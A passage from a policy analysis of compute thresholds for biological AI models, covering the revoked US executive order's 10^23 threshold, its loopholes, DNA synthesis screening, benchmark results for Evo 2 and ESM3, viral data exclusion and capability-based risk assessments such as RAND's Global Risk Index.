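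A developer who wanted to avoid the lower threshold could have added text to the training data. If the developers of xTrimoPGLM-100B had trained it on another 1.1 trillion tokens of ordinary English, proteins would have fallen to 48% of the data. The extra training would have taken 6.6 × 10^23 operations and cost about $460,000 at the chip rental price that Heim and Koessler use. The developers would have avoided the lower threshold by using more compute, whereas staying below a compute threshold normally means building a weaker model.

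The order also leaves open how to measure the share of biological data. Some DNA models treat each nucleotide as a token, while others group six into one token. A dataset with 6 trillion nucleotides and 4 trillion text tokens is 60% biological under the first method but only 20% under the second, because the DNA makes just 1 trillion tokens. Counting characters would avoid this discrepancy, but text tokens usually contain several characters each, so mixed datasets would look less biological than under the first method.

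Repeating training data raises a similar question. A developer might train a model on the same 1.4 trillion protein tokens eight times and on 10 trillion text tokens once. Proteins would then be 12% of the distinct data but 53% of the tokens the model processed.

It is also unclear how the threshold applies to a finished language model that someone trains further on biology. Other researchers made Llama-molinst-protein-7b by fine-tuning a general language model from Meta on instructions about proteins. The fine-tuning was all about biology, but it was tiny compared with the original training. Epoch AI counted both stages and concluded that the model was not primarily biological, which seems the more natural reading.

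### Other ways to word the rule

The simplest fix would be to lower the required share of biological data. A rule could cover models trained with more than 10^23 operations if at least 10% of their data were biological sequences. This would include the 10-trillion-token model with 14% proteins, and developers would need more non-biological data to get below the threshold. But a developer could still avoid the rule by training a model of the same size on the same proteins in a 36-trillion-token dataset, where they would make up only 4% of the data. That model would be trained on just as much biological data as the 10-trillion-token one.

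Setting the threshold at a fixed amount of biological data would solve that problem, but it would treat small and large models alike if they were trained on the same number of tokens. A model with 8 million parameters can process a trillion protein tokens with only 4.8 × 10^19 operations, and it would probably learn much less from them than a model thousands of times larger.

A better version would count the compute spent on biological data by multiplying the total compute by the biological share of the tokens processed. The table compares a threshold of 10^23 for this quantity with the order's wording and the 10% rule. The last two models have the same number of parameters and learn from the same 1.4 trillion protein tokens.

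| Model | "Primarily" biological, above 10^23 | At least 10% biological, above 10^23 | Over 10^23 spent on biological data |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same model with 1.1 trillion text tokens added | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Galactica-120B | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Language model, 14% proteins, 10^25 operations | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
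| Language model, 4% proteins, 3.6 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Galactica would exceed the last threshold only if sequences made up at least 31% of its training, which is unlikely for a model trained mostly on text. The rule therefore wouldn't cover every scientific chatbot. Developers would need to record how much of each kind of data they used, but they usually choose this mixture deliberately. A regulator would still have to decide how to count DNA tokens and how to classify a scientific paper that contains a gene sequence.

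None of these rules distinguishes between kinds of biological data. About 97% of the entries in UniProtKB, a large protein database, come from cellular organisms such as animals, plants and bacteria, and 2% come from viruses. The database had 252 million entries at the time of Epoch AI's study, so about 5 million were viral. At 200 amino acids each, those sequences amount to about a billion tokens. A developer could train a small model on all of them many times over and stay far below 10^23 operations, while a much larger model trained only on plant proteins would exceed that threshold. A separate part of the order directed agencies to review the security risks of releasing federal data that could help someone develop biological weapons.

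A rule based on demonstrated ability would avoid arguments about tokens. It could address the concern about mixed models by covering any model that does as well as a chosen biological model on standard tests, whether its developer trained it on proteins, text or both. Like any capability test, it would need a first filter that can be applied before training, and the compute used on biological data could serve as one.

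### For and against a fixed number

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, was one of the main critics of compute thresholds in 2024. She noted that xTrimoPGLM-100B was already above the biological threshold and that many other models were close to it, although none seemed clearly riskier than earlier models. She thought the threshold may have been too low if it was supposed to mark the point at which biological models become more dangerous. She also identified the loophole in the word "primarily" and warned that separate thresholds would require governments to choose and maintain the right number for every field.

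Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper that draws on her work, argues more broadly that compute is a poor guide to both ability and risk. One of its examples is that much smaller language models, such as Llama 3 8B, outperform Falcon 180B. Cohere develops language models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them, but this example is easy to check and is correct.

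Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds in general, are unsure whether one makes sense for biological models. They separate tools built for one biological task, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, from systems that resemble language models and are trained on large amounts of sequence data, such as ESM3. For tools like AlphaFold, data quality matters much more than it does for chatbots, and research on how ability grows with compute is not well established. They think a threshold could make sense for the larger sequence models, though the evidence for those is also limited.

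Another difficulty is that thousands of companies and university departments could afford to reach this threshold, whereas very few developers can reach the general one. At Heim and Koessler's chip rental price, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000.

Hooker prefers thresholds that move automatically. A regulator could compare biological models only with one another and examine the top 5% or 10% on an index that combines compute with other measures. In a collection the size of Epoch AI's, that would be five to ten models. Officials would not have to revise a number every year, but the number of models they examined would depend on how many weak models they counted. Adding a hundred small student projects to the list would double it, even if the best models stayed the same. Officials would also have to examine the top models in a field where none were dangerous.

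Supporters of a low threshold can argue that setting it too high is more dangerous than making some harmless laboratories fill in forms. The government may not hear about a model that helps someone make a pathogen more contagious, and an outbreak could spread far beyond the people who were targeted. Almost every biological model would fall below a threshold chosen for chatbots. Only a handful of known biological models were above 10^23 while the order was in force, so the government could have looked at each of them.

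Early notice is especially useful in this field because developers tend to publish their models. Epoch AI found that the vast majority of the biological models in its dataset had weights that were free to download. Nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded its weights, so a report before release may be the government's last chance to raise a concern.

Hooker observed that models above the threshold didn't seem riskier. That is a fair objection to treating 10^23 as the point at which models become dangerous. It is a weaker objection to using the number to decide which models developers should report on, because few people had tested these models for misuse and the reports would have provided some of the missing evidence. Heim and Koessler similarly reply that her wider criticism neglects the limited role compute thresholds can play as a first filter.

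The argument about unequal costs holds only if reporting takes little work. In its 2024 proposal for companies above 10^26 operations, the Commerce Department estimated that reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, and it believed that at most 15 companies were above its thresholds for models and computing clusters. That is at least 333 hours each, or about two months of full-time work for one person. This would burden a university group with a $70,000 training run far more than a large technology company. A biological threshold at 10^23 operations therefore needs a much shorter reporting form than the one for frontier chatbots.

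### What happened to the biological threshold

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as possible developers of dual-use foundation models. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would require companies to notify the department every quarter of relevant training runs planned for the next six months.

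The proposed rule contained only the general threshold of 10^26. In the accompanying explanation, the department wrote that it would address biological models above 10^23 "in a separate survey", without giving a date or a reason. Separating them may have been sensible, because a questionnaire written for a chatbot company would suit a protein laboratory badly. But it also meant that the rule would have given developers of biological models no standing duty to report.

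It was unclear whether the order, which applied to "companies", covered the universities that develop many biological models. The department's proposal would have settled this in favour of wider coverage by defining a company to include any organised group of people, with academic institutions and research centres as possible examples.

President Trump revoked the order, including its biological threshold, on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

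The main American rules that followed did not restore a separate threshold for biological models. The AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls that the Biden administration issued in its last days, used 10^26, as Kumar and Manning note. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act each define a frontier model by a single threshold of 10^26. State legislators have introduced hundreds of other AI bills, and some may include a biological threshold, but no such threshold has become an established standard.

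Both state laws require developers of very large models to consider harms that include biological weapons. A chatbot company therefore has to consider whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, while the developer of a DNA model trained with 2.2 × 10^24 operations has no such duty under these laws. That model would need about 45 times as much compute to reach 10^26 operations.

### Checking DNA orders instead of models

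Section 4.4(b) of Executive Order 14110 also addressed the same danger, by aiming to make companies that sell DNA to order check what they were selling and to whom. A biological model only produces a string of letters, so someone who wants to use a harmful design usually has to turn it into a physical molecule. Many laboratories do this by ordering DNA from these companies.

A DNA provider can compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms, check the customer's identity and purpose, and report suspicious orders. The executive order gave the White House's science office 180 days to write a framework for these checks, including criteria for deciding which sequences are a concern. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require recipients to buy only from providers that followed the framework. The Department of Homeland Security had to develop tests of whether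 the screening worked.

The science office published its framework in April 2024. Unlike the compute threshold, screening has kept political support. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. His administration's July 2025 AI plan again called for federally funded institutions to use providers that screen their orders and customers.

Screening avoids most of the problems with the biological threshold. A provider doesn't need to know whether a customer got a sequence from Evo 2, a chatbot, a Chinese protein model or a published paper, or how much compute anyone used. Screening also works for sequences from models that people have already downloaded. And because it applies to individual orders, it puts little burden on researchers who train models but never make anything hazardous.

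The coverage of screening depends on who has to take part. A condition on federal funding doesn't bind a privately funded buyer, who can look for a provider that doesn't screen, possibly in another country. Screening also doesn't address other ways a model could help, such as explaining a laboratory procedure.

Biological models may also make screening less reliable. Many different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, because several groups of three nucleotides can code for the same amino acid. Screening software can deal with this by translating the DNA into protein before comparing it with the database. But a model that designs proteins might also change the amino acids while keeping the harmful function. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO Screening DNA Synthesis and Biorisk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people could use biological design tools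 to alter a dangerous sequence until it no longer matches a prohibited one.

The people who maintain screening software therefore need to know what the best biological models can do, preferably before those models are free to download. The reports under section 4.2 could have given the government some of that information.

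## Evo 2 and ESM3: measuring the state of the art in biological models

Evo 2, a DNA model, and ESM3, a protein model, are both well above the revoked US threshold of 10^23 operations. Their developers published enough detail for outsiders to compare each model's abilities with its training compute. Such comparisons are harder than for chatbots because biologists test DNA and protein models in different ways. Some of the leading models on the best-known protein model test are also far smaller than either Evo 2 or ESM3.

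### What the two models do

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, built Evo 2 with Nvidia and several universities. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant et al.) gives the training compute of the full version, Evo 2 40B, as 2.25 × 10^24 operations.

The smaller version of Evo 2, called Evo 2 7B, has 6.5 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion nucleotides, which comes to 9.4 × 10^22 operations. With the 7 billion parameters in its name, the total would be 1.01 × 10^23. Whether the model is above or below the American threshold therefore depends on which parameter count is used.

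Evo 2 learns by predicting the next nucleotide in a DNA sequence, and it can process up to a million nucleotides at once. It can assign a probability to any DNA sequence, so researchers judge a mutation by comparing the probabilities of the sequence with and without it. If the mutation makes the sequence much less probable, it is more likely to be harmful, because evolution tends to remove harmful changes. Biologists call this zero-shot prediction because the model was not trained on examples of mutations labeled as harmful.

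Evo 2 can also continue a sequence that a user starts. Brixi and colleagues used it to generate versions of a small bacterial genome, each about 600,000 nucleotides long. Nearly 70% of the genes in them resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for the earlier Evo 1. This check was done by software and doesn't show that any of the genomes could keep a cell alive.

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest version of EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion unique tokens, using 1.07 × 10^24 operations. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, processing each token once would have taken only 4.5 × 10^23 operations. That is less than half the reported total, so the model must have processed the average token more than twice.

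ESM3 works with a protein's amino acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure and keywords that describe its function. A user can supply any part of these, and the model fills in the rest. For example, a user can specify where a protein should hold a metal atom and ask for a sequence that fits around it. Hayes and colleagues used ESM3 to design a new fluorescent protein, which glowed when they made it in the laboratory. Only 58% of its sequence matched the most similar known fluorescent protein.

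No newer model appears to have overtaken either Evo 2 or ESM3 on every task. According to the project's code page, *Evo 2*, a later version of Evo 2 with 20 billion parameters performs as well as the 40-billion-parameter one at twice the speed. *GENERator* (2025), which introduces a rival DNA model, tested how well several models could predict the next 30 nucleotides after a sequence of 6,144. GENERator and Evo 2 did much better than the rest, but GENERator's developers designed the test, so it is weak evidence about which of the two is better.

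The ESM team has also released ESM C, a family of models with up to 6 billion parameters. *NFEmbed*, an enzyme study that used several such models, describes ESM C as a parallel family to ESM3. ESM C is meant to turn proteins into numerical summaries for other software, while ESM3 is meant to generate new proteins. A company's newest model therefore doesn't necessarily replace its previous one.

### What the scores mean

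ProteinGym is the standard collection of tests of how well models predict the effects of mutations. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) describes it as 217 experiments covering millions of altered sequences. In each experiment, a laboratory made many versions of one protein and measured how well each worked. The model must rank the versions from worst to best without seeing the measurements.

The score is the Spearman correlation between the model's ranking and the laboratory's, averaged over the experiments. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If the measurements roughly follow a bell curve, a model with a score of 0.5 picks the better of two random versions about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

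The best scores are not far above that. *CCPL* (2023) reported an average of 0.430 for its protein model, compared with 0.422 for the strongest other model it tested. By 2025, the highest averages on ProteinGym's public leaderboard were about 0.52, which raises the share of correct pairs from about 65% to 68%. Researchers still treat ProteinGym as a standard. *MutAtlas* (2026), which trains a protein model on the predictions of other software, uses it as its main test.

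LDDT is a common score for predicted protein structures. It is roughly the share of short distances between atoms that the prediction gets right, within set tolerances, so a perfect prediction scores 1. The published *ESM3 supplement* reports a score of 0.879 for the largest ESM3 model on CAMEO, a set of proteins whose structures laboratories have recently worked out. ESMFold, an older tool built specifically to predict protein structure, scores 0.861.

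In an easier version of the task, the model predicts only which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein. For a protein of 300 amino acids, researchers take the model's 300 most confident guesses and count how many are correct. The largest ESM3 model gets 85% right.

Neither kind of score shows whether a newly designed sequence works, which researchers can only learn by making and testing it. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), an update published a year after the model's release, reports results from such tests. Researchers designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the 285 they tested worked (5.6%). In another experiment, they designed pieces of DNA to be more accessible in one type of human cell than in another, and 4 of 24 produced more than a twofold difference (17%).

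These percentages can't be compared with each other, because whether a phage multiplies is a yes-or-no result, while the twofold difference is a cut-off that the researchers chose. A threefold cut-off might have given a lower success rate for the same designs. The second experiment is also so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 36%.

### Does more compute help?

Larger models clearly do better on several tasks. The three sizes of ESM3 have 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters, and their structure scores rise from 0.777 to 0.848 to 0.879. Hayes and colleagues also trained each model further to follow difficult design requests, and the largest improved most. The larger Evo 2 model was better at completing a gene when given its beginning.

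ESM2, the family before ESM3, has versions from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, but the largest are not the best at predicting the effects of mutations. In ProteinGym's published results, the version with 650 million parameters scores 0.414, the one with 3 billion 0.406 and the one with 15 billion 0.401. The extra compute for a model 23 times larger therefore brought no benefit on this test, though the decline is tiny, about half a percentage point in correctly ordered pairs.

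*From Words to Amino Acids* points to the same size. It tested the predictions ESM2 models could make from each layer. In models with fewer than 650 million parameters, scores improved fairly steadily towards the last layer. In models of that size or larger, scores were already good by the middle layers and improved little after that.

The table compares smaller and larger models on several tests. The ClinVar row shows positions in a ranking, and the others show scores.

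| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Which amino acids touch (CAMEO) | ESM3 1.4B: 0.76 | ESM3 98B: 0.85 |
| Protein structure (CAMEO) | ESM3 1.4B: 0.777 | ESM3 98B: 0.879 |
| Effects of mutations (ProteinGym) | ESM2 650M: 0.414 | ESM2 15B: 0.401 |
| Disease-causing single-letter changes in genes (ClinVar) | Evo 2 7B: fifth | Evo 2 40B: fourth |
| Peptides that can enter the brain | ESM2 150M: about 0.90 | ESM2 650M: 0.86 |

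The last row comes from *INB3P*, which predicts whether peptides (short proteins) can cross the blood-brain barrier. A score of 0.90 means the software scores a random peptide that can cross higher than a random one that can't 90% of the time. The gap between the two models is smaller than the uncertainty in the result, so the comparison is at most a sign that size didn't help. The developers chose the largest model anyway because they expected it to be more useful for later work.

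ClinVar is a public database that records which human gene variants cause disease. On single-letter changes in the parts of genes that code for proteins, Evo 2 40B ranked only one place above the 7B version, despite taking about 24 times as much compute. Three other models beat both. One of them, ESM-1b, has 650 million parameters according to *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge*. That is about a sixtieth as many as Evo 2 40B.

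ESM3 follows a scaling law in the narrow sense that its error in guessing hidden amino acids falls linearly with the logarithm of compute, according to the *ESM3 supplement*. Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds also requires lower error to bring greater ability, but on ProteinGym it does not do so for larger models.

One plausible reason is that a sequence can be common in nature without working especially well. A protein model estimates how likely a sequence is to exist, and its estimate depends partly on which species biologists have collected and how closely those species are related. A small model learns mainly broad patterns, such as which positions in a protein rarely change. A larger one can also learn patterns that come only from which species were collected, and these improve its guesses about hidden amino acids but not about the effects of mutations.

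The test could also have stopped being informative. *One protein is all you need* (2024) describes a method for adapting a model to a single protein before it makes predictions. The method helped small ESM2 and SaProt models more than larger ones, and the study suggests that ProteinGym may be saturated for the larger models. But saturation can't fully explain ESM2's plateau at about 0.41, because other models score about 0.1 higher on the same experiments. ESM2's limit seems to come from learning only from sequences.

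### Why small models can win

If a mutation replaces an amino acid deep inside a folded protein with a much bulkier one, the new one probably won't fit. A model that receives the protein's structure has direct information about how little space there is, while a model that receives only the sequence has to infer this from patterns in millions of other proteins. ProSST, which uses structure, scores about 0.51 on ProteinGym with just 110 million parameters.

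Related sequences help in a similar way. If hundreds of species have a version of the same protein, and one position contains the same amino acid in all of them, a change there is probably harmful. A large model may have stored this information in its parameters during training, but a small model doesn't need to if researchers include the related sequences in its input. GPN-MSA, one of the models that beat Evo 2 on ClinVar, uses aligned genomes from many species.

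Extra information can also reduce the compute needed for training. The smallest ESM3 model, which learned from structures as well as sequences, identifies touching amino acids about as well as the ESM2 model with 3 billion parameters (0.76 against 0.75, within the margin of error), but took about a twenty-seventh of the compute to train.

This weakens the case for using a compute threshold to find the best biological models. A model with 650 million parameters would have to process about 26 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 operations, which is about 18 times the total in all known protein sequences, by Epoch AI's early 2024 estimate. Models of this size would therefore practically never cross the American threshold, even when they lead the field at predicting mutations. Lowering the threshold to include them would also bring in many small models that don't lead at any task.

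The threshold makes more sense for models that generate sequences or predict structures, because size still helps there, though small gains can require much more compute. The largest ESM3 used about 60 times as much compute as the 3-billion-parameter ESM2 model that ESMFold is built around, and it scores 0.018 higher than ESMFold on structure prediction.

Compute used after training also affects the quality of a model's output. Brixi and colleagues combined Evo 2 with two other models, Enformer and Borzoi, to design DNA that is accessible to the cell's machinery in some places and closed in others. Evo 2 proposed many short pieces, the other two models predicted how accessible each would be, and the software kept the best. The designs improved steadily as Evo 2 proposed more pieces per step. A user can therefore get better designs from an unchanged model by running it for longer, and measures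 of training compute would not reflect that improvement.

### Could one score rank biological models?

Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula for language models relies on results from different tests rising and falling together, and on every test being usable with every model. For biological models, often neither condition holds.

ESM3 takes proteins as its input, so it can't assess mutations in the large parts of the genome that don't code for protein. Evo 2 can, and it beat all the other models in Brixi and colleagues' comparison on such mutations. It can also assess changes to proteins from the DNA that codes for them, but it doesn't predict the proteins' three-dimensional structure. AlphaMissense, a specialised tool from Google DeepMind, is better than Evo 2 at assessing single-letter changes in genes but can't assess inserted or deleted letters. A table of each model's score on each test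 would therefore have gaps that further testing couldn't fill.

DNA and protein models are also hard to compare because they are usually tested on separate benchmarks. *NABench* (2025) tests how well DNA and RNA models predict the effects of mutations, as ProteinGym does for protein models. DNA models that can also take the protein tests, such as Evo 2, could link the two sets of results on a common scale like Epoch AI's, but that scale would depend on only a few models.

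Rankings also change from test to test. *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?* examined whether protein models group sequences in the same way as evolutionary trees. In one version of the test, ESM2 overlapped strongly with the tree for 29.9% of the groups, compared with 22.1% for the newer ESM3. ESM3 is better at predicting structure, so a combined score would depend on how much weight each test got. Evo 2's combined score would also depend on weighting, because it ranks first or fourth on ClinVar depending on the type of mutation.

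ProteinGym has results for many models on the same 217 experiments. A regulator could calculate a general factor from these, and it might explain much of the variation in the models' scores. But all 217 are the same kind of task, so the factor would measure how well a model predicts the effects of mutations in proteins. A model that is excellent at designing new proteins might score only moderately.

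It is also hard to say what level should count as high. Unlike GPQA-diamond, ProteinGym has no human score for comparison, because no biologist can rank thousands of versions of a protein from their sequences alone. A regulator could instead base an upper reference point on how well two repetitions of the same experiment agree, since a model can hardly predict random error. A lower reference point could be the score of a simple method that only counts how often each amino acid appears at a position in related proteins. These would help with interpreting a score, but they wouldn't indicate where to set a legal threshold.

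Laboratory results would be the most convincing basis for comparing models that generate sequences, but they are also the slowest to get. In the fluorescent protein project, Hayes and colleagues first made and measured 88 designs, found a dim one that was very different from known proteins, and then tested another 90 to improve it. For whole genomes, Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that making large DNA molecules and inserting them into living cells is expensive and slow.

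Comparing two models fairly takes far more tests than showing that one of them can produce a successful design. If one model's designs succeed 6% of the time and another's 10%, a laboratory would need to test about 700 designs from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The laboratory and the developers would also have to agree on which task to test, because a model might be good at designing enzymes and poor at designing antibodies.

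A successful design may also depend heavily on other software. Evo 2 needed Enformer and Borzoi to select DNA with the right accessibility. The researchers later tested some of these designs in mouse cells, and the measurements closely matched the intended pattern. This is a good result for the combined system, but it can't be credited to Evo 2 alone. Another developer could replace Evo 2 with a different generator and keep the rest.

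A single ranking of all biological models therefore looks unrealistic for now. Separate scores for predicting mutations, predicting structure and designing sequences would be easier to defend. A regulator could also match the filter to the task, using compute as a first filter for generators and a test score for models that predict mutations. But what the EU AI Act calls a "specific type" of input and output would then contain several state-of-the-art thresholds, and someone would have to update each one.

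### Leaving viruses out of the training data

The developers of both models left some viral data out of training because they worried that someone could misuse the models to work on dangerous viruses. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. For ESM3-open, the 1.4-billion-parameter version that researchers can download, EvolutionaryScale removed sequences specific to viruses, along with those of organisms and toxins on an official US list.

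Evo 2 performs very badly on the excluded viruses. Brixi and colleagues found no correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses. When they asked it to generate such proteins, the output was essentially random. They didn't train a second Evo 2 with the viruses included, so it is not clear how well the model would have done without the exclusion.

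The *ESM3 supplement* does include this comparison for ESM3-open. The model scored 0.56 on the structures of viral proteins, and a version trained with the same compute and no exclusion scored 0.60, which is a much smaller effect. A model can probably predict many viral structures from what it has learned about other proteins.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) gives the most systematic evidence. The team, which includes researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, trained ESM2-type models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. In the largest models, excluding viral proteins lowered the average ProteinGym score on 31 viral experiments by 0.124 and left the score on the 186 others almost unchanged. The drop on viral experiments was 0.068 at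 650 million parameters and indistinguishable from chance in smaller models.

Excluding viral data from training lowers scores on viral proteins more for large models than for small ones. With viral data included, going from the smallest model to the largest raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196. With it excluded, the same increase in size raised the score by only 0.071. Scores on non-viral proteins rose by about 0.23 either way. The benefit of extra compute therefore depended on the training data, and two models with identical compute and architecture ended up with quite different abilities.

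The protection is limited, though. Most of the drop came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none. Maiwald and colleagues also found that the effect doesn't last if others modify an openly released model, and they consider exclusion only a moderately effective safeguard.

Only about one in seven ProteinGym experiments involves a virus, so a drop of 0.124 on those lowers a plain average over all of them by about 0.018. A regulator looking at a general benchmark score would therefore hardly notice the change in the ability that worried the developers. Training compute wouldn't show it at all, since a developer can leave out the viruses and train on other sequences for just as long.

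It is less clear whether a developer should get credit for the exclusion when a regulator classifies its model. A developer could argue that the European Commission's rule against counting safeguards shouldn't apply, because leaving out data changes what the model can do, while a filter only blocks some of its answers. This argument is reasonable for a model that stays on the company's servers, but much weaker for one that anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls what happens to it.

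## Thresholds based on dangerous biological capabilities

Maiwald and colleagues' experiment showed that a general benchmark score can hide a change in what a model can do with viruses. A regulator worried about misuse could therefore test biological models directly for harmful abilities instead of ranking them. It would publish a list of those abilities and apply extra duties to any model with at least one of them.

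Because this kind of threshold is absolute, the regulator doesn't have to decide which models to compare. A DNA model, a protein model and a chatbot would all fall under the same rule if each could help someone make a pathogen more contagious. The hard part is deciding which dangerous capabilities to list and finding tests that detect them.

### Which abilities to look for

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues propose such a list in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025). They start from an older debate among biologists about dual-use research, experiments that could help make either a medicine or a weapon. US policy already had categories for the most worrying experiments, and Pannu and colleagues give examples of what an AI model would have to do to achieve similar results.

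The abilities concern the properties that make a pathogen or toxin dangerous, such as how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people and whether it can evade immunity. An earlier version of the paper, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), uses broader headings from a National Academies report. These include re-creating known pathogens, making existing ones more dangerous and creating new ones.

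Most of the abilities on the 2025 list were still prospects when it appeared. Pannu and colleagues considered only one of their examples, generating virus variants that evade immunity, fully realised and scientifically validated. Vaccine developers want that ability too, because it helps them prepare for variants that haven't appeared yet. A model's having a listed ability is therefore a reason for precautions but not, by itself, for a ban.

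Biosecurity rules have often relied on lists of named pathogens, which are easy to follow. Pannu and colleagues think such lists still work for controlling access to whole organisms, but not for testing AI models. Biotechnology increasingly combines parts of different organisms, so a dangerous design may not belong to any listed species. A list can also create false confidence that anything missing from it is safe. Pannu and colleagues would instead test whether a model can, for example, make a pathogen spread more easily, whichever pathogen someone starts with.

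They also reject "bioweapons planning" as the capability to test for. In the 2024 version, they call the phrase ambiguous and hard to apply to anything except a language model. It also leaves out accidents. They would assess the danger regardless of what the user intends, because a researcher with no bad intentions could use a model to design something dangerous and then lose control of it.

### Why pandemics come first

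Evaluators can't test a model for every way biology could hurt someone, so Pannu and colleagues want them to start with abilities that could lead to a pandemic in people, or to similar outbreaks in animals or plants. A toxin or a pathogen that doesn't spread between people can kill many of those exposed to it, but the harm is limited to them. A transmissible pathogen can reach people far from the original release, and there may be few chances to stop it.

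Traditional laboratory safety pays more attention to common, less serious accidents. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge this difference but point out that the 2024 US policy on dual-use research also gave top priority to experiments that could increase a pathogen's pandemic potential. President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy in May 2025, so it is no longer a settled precedent.

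It makes sense to test for pandemic risks first, because biological tests are expensive and few people can run them. There is less reason to limit a law to those risks. A model that made a deadly toxin much easier to produce could endanger thousands of people without any risk of a pandemic, and most legislators would presumably want to know about it. Pannu and colleagues think that all the capabilities on their list deserve assessment, not only those that could lead to a pandemic.

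### From a test to a decision

Pannu and colleagues want each capability tested differently in different types of model, because a DNA model, unlike a chatbot, can't answer a bank of questions about virology. Evo 2's developers, for example, turned ProteinGym into a safety test by looking separately at its experiments on human viruses.

Developers would run these tests before releasing a model. The results would be compared with thresholds set in advance, each tied to specific precautions, such as restricting who can use the model or asking a government to weigh its risks and benefits. Pannu and colleagues want developers to disclose the precautions before training starts. Otherwise a developer could decide, after seeing the results, that they weren't alarming enough to require precautions.

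They give no numbers for these thresholds, and it is hard to see what the numbers could be based on. If a model's Spearman correlation on viral proteins rises from 0.4 to 0.5, it ranks mutations better, but nobody knows how much easier that makes it to cause an outbreak. For comparison, they cite an early threshold from Anthropic, which a model crossed if it raised accuracy on advanced questions relevant to bioweapons by 25% over Google alone. That threshold had a number and a sensible baseline, but Anthropic hadn't published the questions, and a set of questions is of little use for assessing a protein model.

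Pannu and colleagues expect some of the abilities to improve together. If they did, a few tests might be enough to identify most of the worrying models, much as four benchmarks produced a stable ranking of language models. But they say this needs further research, and the inconsistent rankings of DNA and protein models on ordinary tests are a reason for caution. They add that it would be useful if tests showed most biological models to be harmless, since those models could then stay unrestricted.

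### The Global Risk Index

The research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to apply this kind of assessment to the whole field in their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools (2025). These tools include large sequence models and much smaller programs that do one job.

According to Zakaria (2026) in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation from RAND Europe, the team looked for tools in eight categories:

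- viral vector design (modifying viruses to carry genes into cells, as in gene therapy)
- protein engineering
- design of small biological molecules
- genetic modification and genome design
- prediction of pathogens' properties
- prediction of how pathogens and their hosts interact
- modelling of the immune system and vaccine design
- design, simulation and automation of experiments

The search produced 1,131 tools from 76 countries, though BlueDot Impact (2025), an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, gives 1,107 in its summary. According to both sources, the team chose 57 state-of-the-art tools for detailed assessment. These came from 24 countries.

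The assessors then scored each of the 57 tools for abilities relevant to misuse, maturity (whether it works reliably enough to use) and availability (how easy it is to obtain). They combined these scores to place each tool at one of three levels. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes the highest level as "Red", for tools of high concern, and the next as "Amber", for tools that need case-by-case follow-up.

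| Level | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that eight of the 13 tools in the top group (61.5%) were fully open source.

These shares describe only the 57 finalists. Because the finalists were at the front of the field, the 23% rated highly dangerous can't be extrapolated to all 1,131 tools. The selection could also have missed some dangerous tools, since an older tool that has fallen behind its competitors may still be able to do something harmful. Starting with the state of the art therefore reintroduces a relative threshold into an otherwise absolute assessment.

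Outsiders can't easily check the ratings because the index doesn't name the tools it assessed, as Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a weekend hackathon. They assume the index withholds the names so that attackers can't use it to find dangerous tools. That is a good reason, but without the names a developer can't look up or dispute its own rating. They also report that protein engineering had the most tools in need of immediate action.

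Including availability in the score makes sense if the aim is to estimate present danger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly bases its risk tiers on a tool's abilities, how accessible it is and how serious the consequences could be. Its tiers depend on context because the same ability can support ordinary drug research or contribute to serious misuse.

Including availability in a legal threshold causes a timing problem. An unreleased model is not available to outsiders, so it would score low while a regulator could still act, and its score would jump on release, when it was too late. A rule would have to use the developer's planned form of release. RAND intends to offer developers a calculator that works roughly like this. They would enter a model's characteristics and their deployment choices, and get a risk estimate and suggested safeguards. RAND doesn't want the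 result to serve as a safety certificate.

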